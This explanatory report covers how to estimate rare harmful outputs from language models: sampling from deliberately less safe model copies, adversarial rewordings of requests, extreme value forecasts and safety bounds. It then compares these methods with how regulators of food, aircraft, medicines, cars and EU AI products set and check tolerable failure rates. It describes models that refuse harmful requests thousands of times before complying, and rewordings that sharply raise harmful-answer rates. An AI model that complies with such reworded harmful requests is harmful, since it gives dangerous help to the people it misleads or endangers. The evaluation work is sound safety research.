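An unsuitable copy can also make a model look safer than it is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the copy almost never writes. Most tests will include none of these answers, and their estimates will be about half the true probability. An occasional test will include one and give it an enormous weight, so its estimate will be far too high. The estimates are right on average, but a regulator who sees only one will probably see one that is too low. The paper's remedy is to look for a copy that makes every kind of harmful answer more likely by a similar factor.

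### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues used a method that needed less computation, so they could test many versions of each request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. Grok-3 refused to reword four others, which concerned biosecurity. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

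This comparison uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording changes the probability less. However, the worst wording can account for most of the average probability. If users were equally likely to choose the original or any of the 25 rewordings, Phi-4 would answer this request harmfully at least 0.7% of the time, more than 7,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

The researchers also tested whether estimates for some requests could predict the worst case among others. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose per-prompt probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

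1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and it predicted the results for the remaining 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both groups. Real users, however, also raise topics that no tester thought of.

### Forecasting from a small test

A deployed model will receive inputs worse than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, forecast how bad the worst inputs will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

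The method starts with an estimate of the per-prompt probability p for every test input. It converts each one to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of data, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of inputs that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to inputs rarer than any they tested. If Q(n) is the score that only one input in n exceeds, the line is

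ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b come from the fit.

When probabilities are written as powers of ten, the forecast shrinks the exponent by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of inputs. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% have per-prompt probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more steps take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 inputs should fail about once in 60 attempts. If the top 1% had started at 10⁻⁵ instead, the same calculation would give about 1 in 360, so a handful of test inputs can change the forecast considerably.

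In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely four Anthropic models were to respond with one specified harmful sentence. They used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

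Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since those 72% were wrong by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

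The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model. The extreme-value forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. Those forecasts, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

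Measuring how likely a model is to produce one specified sentence takes little computation, because the probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. But a model can convey the same information in many other words, so this measure understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the keyword's probability for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. However, the probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which leaves less room for error when it is measured as a factor, and the average error was still 17 percentage points.

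All of these forecasts extend to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. A forecast from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic would have to extend to more than a million times as many. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They suggest that a developer could approximate this by testing on past queries or on queries from a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model.

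### Newer ways to estimate a rare failure

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages that a tester can each estimate from a modest sample. If a failure requires six stages, and one in ten of the attempts that reach each stage gets through it, the overall probability is one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished answers. Its method samples from the original model and regularly shifts effort towards answers that seem likely to become harmful, using the model's internal representations as a guide, so testers don't need to train or choose a separate copy of the model.

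Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate rare events using splitting on a model's internal activity, and they propose a way to score such estimates. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. It can also penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When the two penalties were roughly equal, their method beat the alternatives on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. Before choosing a method, a regulator therefore needs to decide how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

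The experiment was much simpler than testing a real chatbot. The three models had between one and four layers, and the rare event was a single token becoming the most probable next token after a random input. Earlier researchers had obtained the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Even that many runs would produce, on average, only about four cases of an event with a probability of one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic tool, not a way to certify safety.

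*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. They therefore test the mathematics more than the safety of any product.

Another approach is to extrapolate from interpolated models, which are blends of the original model and a less safe version in several proportions. The less safe blends fail often enough for a tester to measure their failure rates and extend the trend to the original. The estimate depends on the trend continuing into the range where failures are too rare to observe.

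### Bounds and waiting times

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful answer, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low. The method treats all possible answers to a request as a tree that branches at every token. A program searches for branches that the judge labels as harmful and adds up their probabilities. Any harmful branches it has not found could only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound if the judge is right.

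In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B about robbing a bank, at a temperature of 0.4. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search found that the probability of a harmful answer was at least about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, and its Clopper-Pearson upper bound was 10%. The true probability could lie anywhere between those figures. The lower bound would disprove a provider's claim that its model never gives such an answer, but it cannot show that the model is safe enough to approve. Several other tests counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word on a three-word list, even in a warning.

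*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. Many prompts produce no unsafe answer before the tester's budget runs out. Davidov and colleagues adapt methods that medical researchers use for the same problem, when patients outlive a study. They train a program to predict the number of answers from the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to adjust the predictions. For 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than the adjusted prediction.

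Researchers tested this prediction method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete about 100,000 half-sentences. An automated classifier labelled each of about 30 million completions as toxic or non-toxic. The adjusted predictions came close to the 90% target, with little variation between runs.

Such a prediction is easy to misread. If answers are independent and one in 10,000 is unsafe, the average wait for an unsafe answer is 10,000 answers, but the first has a 10% chance of coming within about 1,050. The guarantee holds only on average over all prompts, so it could fail for most prompts in a less common language and still reach 90% overall. It also depends on future prompts resembling those used for the adjustment.

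A chatbot can also fail at any turn of a conversation, so the risk adds up. If each answer has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, a 20-turn conversation is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of being safe throughout. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter guarantees from patterns in how conversations develop. On six models, measured safety was higher than the guaranteed minimum.

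Wang and colleagues instead sampled whole conversations. They tested six large models on 68 harmful scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, with 50 conversations for each combination of scenario and question-selection method. GPT-4o judged the conversations. This sample was large enough to reveal frequent failures, but 50 safe conversations still leave an upper bound of 7.1% on the failure rate.

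### From test requests to real use

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Angell and colleagues tested five models, four of which have between one and eight billion parameters, and none of which reasons before answering. Jones and colleagues studied larger commercial models, as did Wang and colleagues, but developers have since released much stronger ones. The experiments establish that a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply, but not how often a current chatbot does so.

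The inputs are a larger obstacle, because StrongREJECT consists entirely of harmful requests, which are only part of what real users send. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a request of this kind, and the model answers such requests harmfully once in 1,000 attempts on average. These requests would then produce only one harmful output per 10 million messages. A regulator who applied the laboratory rate of one in 1,000 to all messages would overstate the danger from such requests by a factor of 10,000.

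The experiments also provide little evidence about people who come to harm without looking for it, such as someone who asks about a painkiller. The closest evidence comes from the test of invented facts, which used 20 leading questions. Angell and colleagues explain that ordinary prompts produce such failures too rarely for them to check their method by direct sampling. They suggest simulating ordinary users as a next step.

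### Who could use which method

The methods require different levels of access to a model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

| Method | What it gives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bounds for a chosen mix of conversations | Outputs only |
| Davidov and colleagues | Minimum wait before an unsafe answer | Outputs only, in large numbers |
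| Jones and colleagues | Forecast of the worst input | Token probabilities, or many more outputs |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Guaranteed minimum for one input | Token probabilities and activations |
| Liu and colleagues | Estimate of a rare failure | Activations |
| Parulekar and Liu | Estimate for a single token over many inputs | Activations |
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate for one input | Weights |

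A laboratory can use all of these methods on its own models, and anyone with enough computing power can use them on open ones. An outside auditor who has only customer access to a closed model can use only the methods that rely on outputs, which are the least efficient for very rare failures. A regulator without access to the weights could ask the provider for the estimates and then check some of them.

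Such checks work much better for high estimates than for low ones. A few hundred answers can test a reported rate of one failure in 100, but testing a reported rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million answers, by the rule of three. To check the lower rate with fewer answers, the regulator or an auditor would need to access the model's weights or examine the provider's calculations in detail.

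Commercial chatbots often include filters that are separate from the model, and an auditor with access to the weights who tested only those would miss the filters' effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the low failure rates of Amazon's Nova Premier largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Testing the finished service would measure what its users receive.

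## What other product regulators tolerate and how they check it

Someone still has to decide what failure rate is tolerable, however well a laboratory measures it. Regulators of food, aircraft, medicines and cars faced this choice long before AI. Some set a maximum rate, some forbid the failure but inspect so few items that some failures get through, and some set no rate in advance and act when they receive enough reports of harm.

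### Sampling a batch of goods

Acceptance sampling means accepting or rejecting a whole batch of goods after inspecting a random sample of it. The US military developed its sampling tables during the Second World War so that it could buy munitions without inspecting every item. The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), now in its third edition, descends from those tables.

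A buyer who uses the tables first chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO defines as the highest average percentage of defective items considered acceptable. The buyer and the supplier usually agree on it in their contract. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items with an AQL of 1.5%. The buyer inspects 125 items, accepts the batch if at most five are defective, and otherwise returns it to the supplier. After repeated rejections, the buyer moves to "tightened" inspection, which allows only three defective items in 125.

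The sum behind the Clopper-Pearson interval also gives the chance that a batch passes, if k is the number of defective items allowed and p is the share of the supplier's output that is defective. Plotting this chance against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. For the example, some points on the curve are:

| True share defective | Chance of passing, normal inspection | Chance of passing, tightened inspection |
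|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the AQL) | 99% | 88% |
| 3% | 83% | 48% |
| 5% | 40% | 12% |
| 7.5% | 9% | 1% |

A batch exactly at the AQL almost always passes, and the buyer can count on rejecting a batch only when its defect rate is about five times the AQL. By contrast, a model exactly at the limit passes the zero-failure test only 5% of the time. An AI authority that copied an AQL plan and used the AQL as its limit would therefore approve many models with failure rates well above that limit.

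Buyers accept this because they expect many batches from the same supplier, and the rules change with the supplier's record. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a predecessor of the ISO standard, calls for tighter inspection when two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row. Inspection returns to normal after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting goods on the basis of samples until the supplier has corrected the problem. The 2026 ISO edition adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some batches when a supplier's record is consistently good.

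A buyer can also inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates the effect when the buyer checks 52 items from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. However bad the incoming goods are, the average share of defects after inspection never exceeds about 3.7%, because good batches contain few defects and most bad ones get a full inspection.

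Public law can also include acceptance sampling plans. In one double-sampling plan from a US rule on food containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an inspector who cannot accept or reject a batch after examining 228 containers must examine 288 more. The batch passes if the 516 containers have at most three defects in total.

Two provisions of the Department of Defense's standard matter for AI. Choosing an AQL gives a supplier no right to deliver defective items, so the customer can still reject each one it finds. The standard also covers only AQLs of 0.01% or higher and states that its plans are unsuitable where defects number a few per million. Many of the harms that worry AI regulators are rarer than that.

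### Short packs and contaminated food

A machine that fills coffee packs cannot put exactly 500 grams in each one. Under an EU directive of 1976, the packs in a batch must contain at least the stated quantity on average. For a 500-gram pack, the directive also sets a tolerable error of 15 grams. Only a small share of packs, by convention about 2.5%, may fall below 485 grams, and none may fall below 470 grams, a shortfall of twice the tolerable error.

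The packer has to check quantities during production, and official inspectors test batches by sampling. For a batch of more than 3,200 packs, an inspector weighs 80. The batch passes this part of the test if at most three are below 485 grams, and fails if seven or more are. If four to six are, the inspector weighs another 80, and the batch passes if at most eight of the 160 are below the limit. A batch in which 5% of packs are too light, twice the conventional share, still passes about 65% of the time. Inspectors can keep a failed batch off the market, and in Britain the packer may also have committed an offence.

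Inspectors cannot enforce the ban on grossly short packs by sampling. If an inspector finds none in a sample of 160, up to about 1.9% of the batch could still be grossly short, by the rule of three. The ban therefore depends on packers running every pack over an automatic scale that ejects the light ones.

Food law often requires that tests find no dangerous bacteria, but a contaminated batch can still pass. European Commission rules on powdered infant formula require 30 samples of 25 grams from a batch, all free of *Salmonella*. An international commission of food microbiologists recommends 60 samples for the most sensitive foods. If 5% of the food is contaminated, the chance that all 60 samples are clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. With 30 samples, that chance rises to 21%. If only 1% of the food is contaminated, even 60 samples miss it 55% of the time.

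These figures assume that the bacteria are spread randomly through the batch. In practice they often cluster, for instance where water dripped onto a conveyor, and a sampler can miss the cluster. Food authorities therefore rely mainly on controlling the production process. A producer must identify the steps where contamination can enter or survive, such as heating, and monitor them continuously. When a test does find *Salmonella*, the producer has to withdraw or recall the batch, even though one positive sample is weak evidence of how much of the batch is contaminated.

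An AI regulator that announced "zero tolerance" for a dangerous answer and tested 60 outputs would be in the same position as the food inspector. In practice, the number of outputs tested would determine the rate of dangerous answers it tolerated, and few members of the public would know that rate.

### Aircraft and the billion-hour target

European and US regulators require that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means an average of about once in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from accident statistics, which showed that serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours and that about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. That gives one in 10 million for all system failures combined. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions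 and divided the total equally among them. Less severe failures may occur more often, up to about once in 100,000 hours for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

Test flights can't verify a rate of one failure in a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli's arithmetic for life-critical software shows. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, the rate rises to about one in 10 million hours, 100 times the one-in-a-billion target. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into finding shared causes. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable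 that failure seems.

Software does not fit this calculation because every copy contains the same mistakes. Aviation regulators require stricter specification, review and testing for software whose errors would have worse consequences, rather than asking manufacturers to estimate its probability of failure. Developers must be able to trace each piece of critical code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the billions of numbers in a language model.

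A manufacturer that cannot make the case gets no certificate. If a danger emerges later, the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An automatic system that relied on a single sensor contributed to both crashes, and Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. A calculated failure rate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude if it rests on wrong assumptions about how people will behave, and a chatbot's safety depends far more on its users' behaviour than an airliner's does.

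### Medicines and the reactions that trials miss

Medicines regulators set no general limit on serious side effects. They approve a drug if they judge that its benefits outweigh its risks for a defined group of patients, so a cancer drug may cause reactions that would be unacceptable in a cold remedy. They also approve drugs knowing that the evidence is incomplete. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be 1 in 1,000.

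In trials of RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, five of about 10,000 infants who received it developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who did not. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The United States approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, and the health authorities suspended its use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, and developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

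The monitoring of medicines after approval is called pharmacovigilance. Much of it rests on spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and companies, which rarely reveal how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. Analysts therefore look for disproportionality, meaning that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

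PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 200,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 2% / 0.5% = 4. One widely used rule flags a drug and reaction for review when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports link the two, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

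Regulators use a high ratio to decide which reactions to investigate. It does not prove that the drug caused the reaction or show how often the drug causes it. A newspaper story can prompt a wave of reports, and the reaction may come from an illness the patients already had, as when people taking a drug for liver disease report liver problems. A study then compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Depending on the result, the regulator may add a warning, restrict the drug to certain patients or withdraw it.

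### When failures after sale amount to a defect

Car regulators in the United States often have to judge a product already on the road. The test they use comes from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 wheels of one type to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The government wanted the company to notify the owners of a safety defect. GM replied that owners had overloaded their trucks.

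The court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The number must be more than trivial but need not be a substantial percentage of the parts made. Whether it is significant depends on facts such as the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government submitted statements from 160 owners describing 436 broken wheels, about one for every 1,900 fitted. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have brought the total to 1,503, or about one in 540. The court accepted this as a significant number.

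GM argued that only failures within its stated load limits should count. The court rejected this because the law protects people who use vehicles as people actually do, and one of GM's own lawyers had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Foreseeable misuse therefore counts as normal operation. If a part should last for the life of the vehicle, the government does not have to prove why each one failed. The manufacturer then has to show that the failures came from gross abuse it could not have foreseen. The court explained that loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds would be gross abuse, even if a handful of owners probably did it.

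GM's statements to its customers also mattered. A plate on every truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. Some dealers had assured buyers that the trucks could carry large campers. But some owners had clearly loaded their trucks well beyond the true limit, so the court sent the case back for a trial on whether this was gross abuse.

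Under the law at the time, a manufacturer whose vehicles had a safety defect had to notify the owners. Since 1974, manufacturers have also had to repair the defect for free, and this duty now applies to driverless cars too. GM had sent owners letters warning about overloading, but the court found that the letters could not replace a notice that the wheels themselves were defective. The test is separate from product liability law, under which an injured person claims damages.

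The test works best when failures leave physical evidence. The government lost *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), a later case about cars whose brakes were said to lock. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the many broken wheels documented in the earlier case. A broken wheel has plainly failed, but a car may skid because of a faulty brake, a careless driver or a wet road.

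### Combining probability with severity

A US statute requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect in an ordinary consumer product that could create a "substantial product hazard". Under the statute, that depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk and any other relevant consideration. There is no minimum failure rate. Under the Commission's regulations, even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious or likely. The company must report within 24 hours of learning of the defect, although it may first take about ten working days to investigate. The Commission can order the company to warn the public and to repair, replace or refund the product, and can seek a fine for late reporting.

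EU authorities use a more formal method to decide when to alert one another through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous products. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains the current rules, which replaced guidelines from 2019 and have applied since 13 December 2024. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2024), an authority first describes a harm scenario, the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. It then judges how severe the harm would be, considering who uses the product and how, and combines this with the harm's probability to determine the level of risk.

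The 2019 guidelines did this with a table. These rows show how it worked:

| Probability of the injury over the product's lifetime | First aid is enough | Visit to an emergency department | Hospital stay or lasting damage | Possible death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
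| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

When an authority finds a serious risk and takes action, such as ordering a recall, it must notify the other countries through Safety Gate. The numbers depend heavily on the scenario the authority chooses, so they are less objective than they look. BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, calls risk assessment under the older guidelines "a subjective process" in its publication *Safety Gate* and advises authorities to document it well.

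Suppose an authority applies the table to a chatbot. One output in a million recommends a poisonous dose, one reader in 50 follows the advice, and the result can be fatal. An average user who receives 1,300 outputs a year has a yearly chance of poisoning of about 1 in 38,000, which is a "high" risk. Over four years the chance is about 1 in 9,600, which is a "serious" risk. The rating therefore depends on the product's lifetime, which is less clear for a chatbot than for a kettle, because the service may run for years while the provider replaces the model every few months. The authority would have to decide whether the product is the service or the model, and that decision could determine whether the chatbot triggers an alert.

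### Where the comparison breaks down

Acceptance sampling assumes that a batch contains both good and bad items. Copies of a model are identical, so inspecting 125 copies is no better than inspecting one. An authority can instead treat each output as an item, which works for chatbot B because its failures are random. Chatbot A's failure on one misspelling is more like a design fault in a car than a defective part in a batch.

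A shared flaw also weakens redundancy. If a provider uses a second copy of a model to check the first copy's answers, the second will probably approve a dose that the first wrongly rated as safe. More harmful answers would then get through than the one in a million expected if each copy independently missed one in 1,000. Models from different developers may make the same mistakes too, since they are trained on much of the same text.

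But a shared flaw is much easier to repair. In 1969 GM offered to replace roughly 200,000 wheels on about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. By May 1974 it had replaced about 66,000 of the wheels. A chatbot provider can change the model on its own servers for every user within hours, although it can't do this for models that people have downloaded.

A chatbot's failure rate depends on what its users type, unlike the weight of a coffee pack, which is the same whoever buys it. Car and medicines regulators have more experience with failure rates that vary with use. The D.C. Circuit noted that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because the police drive differently. Similarly, a model could be acceptable in a coding tool but defective in a companion app for teenagers.

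Frequent changes to models cause problems for nearly every regime. The ISO standard applies to a continuing series of batches from one producer and one production process. An authority might treat successive versions of a model as batches and test more strictly after a bad one, but retraining can change the production process. Spontaneous reporting is slow. Reports about RotaShield took almost a year to lead to its suspension, and a provider that updates its model weekly would have released about 45 versions in that time. Under EU rules, reports about biological medicines, which can vary between batches, should include the brand name and batch number. Reports about chatbots would similarly need the exact model version and its settings.

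Severity is hardest to compare when the harm is not physical. Most people would rank a burn below an amputation, but there is no agreed ranking for a false accusation of fraud, a discriminatory reply to a job applicant and the leak of a home address. The Commission's annexes cover public interests other than health and safety. They require authorities to identify and evaluate the different harms in light of the law that protects each interest, but leave the weighing to the authority. The harm from a false accusation also depends on who reads it, since the same sentence might do nothing in a private chat but end a career if an employer sees it.

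### Which rules suit which harms

The rules on prepackaged goods are a good model for frequent, minor errors, such as wrong prices or opening hours. A regulator could set a required average accuracy, allow a small share of larger errors and forbid gross ones. Sampling can check the average and the share of larger errors. To meet the ban on gross errors, a provider would need to check every answer automatically, for example against a shop's own price list. This is feasible when a database contains the correct answer, but most advice has no comparable reference to check against.

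Medicines are the closest parallel to rare but serious errors in health advice. In both cases, tests before release miss some of the harms, the danger varies between users, and banning the product would also cause harm. A regulator could approve a chatbot for defined uses and require the provider to collect reports of harm and investigate clusters of similar cases. This could even improve on drug safety monitoring, because providers know how many answers they have sent, while drug companies seldom know how many pills people have taken. But a patient who becomes ill after taking a drug has a reason to see a doctor, who may report the case, while someone who follows bad advice may never connect the harm to the chatbot.

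The General Motors test suits flaws that emerge after release and that anyone can reproduce, like the misspelt brand name. An authority could act on a modest number of documented failures without first agreeing on a tolerable rate. It could compare the model with similar ones to help judge whether the number is significant. Misspellings, vague questions and angry messages are foreseeable. The gross-abuse defence is less suitable for requests to help build a weapon, because the safeguards against such requests exist to stop people who abuse the system.

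For those catastrophic harms, aviation's ban on single points of failure is more useful than its numerical thresholds. Some researchers have proposed borrowing the thresholds, but nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. A regulator could still require several safeguards that work in different ways, such as a filter, limits on who can use the system and human review of suspicious accounts, and ask the provider to look for anything that would defeat them all at once. This is harder than it is for aircraft because attackers deliberately search for such weaknesses.

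None of these regimes fits defamation well. A regulator could compare how often providers' chatbots make false statements about named people, but a low rate would not repair the reputation of someone who was defamed. That person needs the provider to correct the false statement and stop repeating it.

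## Test evidence in conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk AI systems as products whose safety the provider must show before sale. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or decides how urgently emergency patients need care. Test results are part of the evidence, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate, and the draft standard on risk management leaves that choice to the provider.

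### What a provider has to show

The central rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the AI system does. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk, which is the risk remaining after these measures, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't specify who judges, but since the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

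Article 9(8) requires providers to test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For a chatbot that sorts emergency patients, one metric might be the share of replies that tell a seriously ill person to wait, and the threshold would be the highest share the provider accepts. Fixing both in advance stops a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. But the provision does not set the threshold's size or unit, the number of trials or a confidence level.

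Suppose the provider sets a threshold of 1 failure in 1,000 replies, tests 500 replies and finds no failures. The observed failure rate of zero is below the threshold, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6 in 1,000, which is above it. A chatbot that failed at twice the threshold rate would still show no failures in 37% of such tests. Article 9(8) doesn't specify whether the observed rate or the upper bound has to meet the threshold, and for rare failures that choice largely determines whether a system passes.

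Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. A hospital can learn little about rare harm from a declared accuracy of 97%. The other 3% could all be patients with a sprained wrist whom the chatbot sends to a doctor too soon, or they could include a few patients with heart attacks whom it sends home. The hospital needs a separate failure rate for patients with heart attacks, which Article 15 does not expressly require.

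Article 43 determines who checks the evidence. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body has to see the tests before sale. Biometric systems such as face recognition need an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in a product already covered by its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's procedure. If a notified body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. Where no notified body is involved, the results stay in the provider's technical documentation, which national authorities can demand.

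### A draft standard without levels

A harmonised standard could have supplied the missing number. In May 2026, JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the EU-recognised standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sent out the draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) for comment. The draft requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable ...".

That sentence follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, almost word for word. The approach has worked tolerably well for devices, where notified bodies examine most of the riskier products and doctors have long experience of which complications are acceptable. A company that assesses its own recruitment software has no outside examiner and no comparable experience to draw on. Its criterion can also be objective but far too lax, since a limit of 1 in 100 is as objective as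 a limit of 1 in a million.

Clause 4 makes management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria, and it separates the criteria for each residual risk from those for the overall residual risk. This separation matters for rare failures because small risks add up. If a chatbot has 50 independent ways to cause serious harm, each with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 replies, a provider that looked only at single hazards could approve all 50, even though together they make about 1 reply in 2,000 harmful.

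The draft defines acceptable risk as a level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", but a provider can't look those values up. It describes consultation as a useful way to take different views into account when setting criteria, and it allows charities, independent experts or ombudspersons to represent the people affected. However, nobody has asked the public how many missed heart attacks would be acceptable from a triage chatbot.

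Clause 8 covers the test plan, tests under real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. The provider keeps the written plan in its risk management file. According to a note in the definitions, the final test report "may contain statistical analysis", so a report that gave only the number of failures, without a confidence bound, would still fit the definition.

Fundamental rights are harder to fit into this scheme. Under the draft, any interference with a right counts as harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. This makes some failures easier to count. If a chatbot reveals someone's medical history to a stranger, the interference is complete as soon as the stranger reads it, whereas the harm from recommending a dangerous dose depends on whether the reader follows the advice.

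The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which may never be limited, from qualified rights, which may be limited under legal conditions. For an absolute right, such as the right not to suffer degrading treatment, the only tolerable rate of violation consistent with the right is zero, which no finite number of tests can demonstrate. For a qualified right, such as privacy, a court asks whether an interference had a legal basis and a proportionate aim, and a random leak has neither, however rare it is. Annex C discusses criteria for interference with qualified rights, but it is informative and therefore not binding.

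### Standards behind schedule

A standard has its full legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it then get a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. This shift can decide a borderline case, where the limit falls between the lower and upper confidence bounds. If the standard sets no levels, an authority would first have to show that the provider's own limit was too lax or wrongly set.

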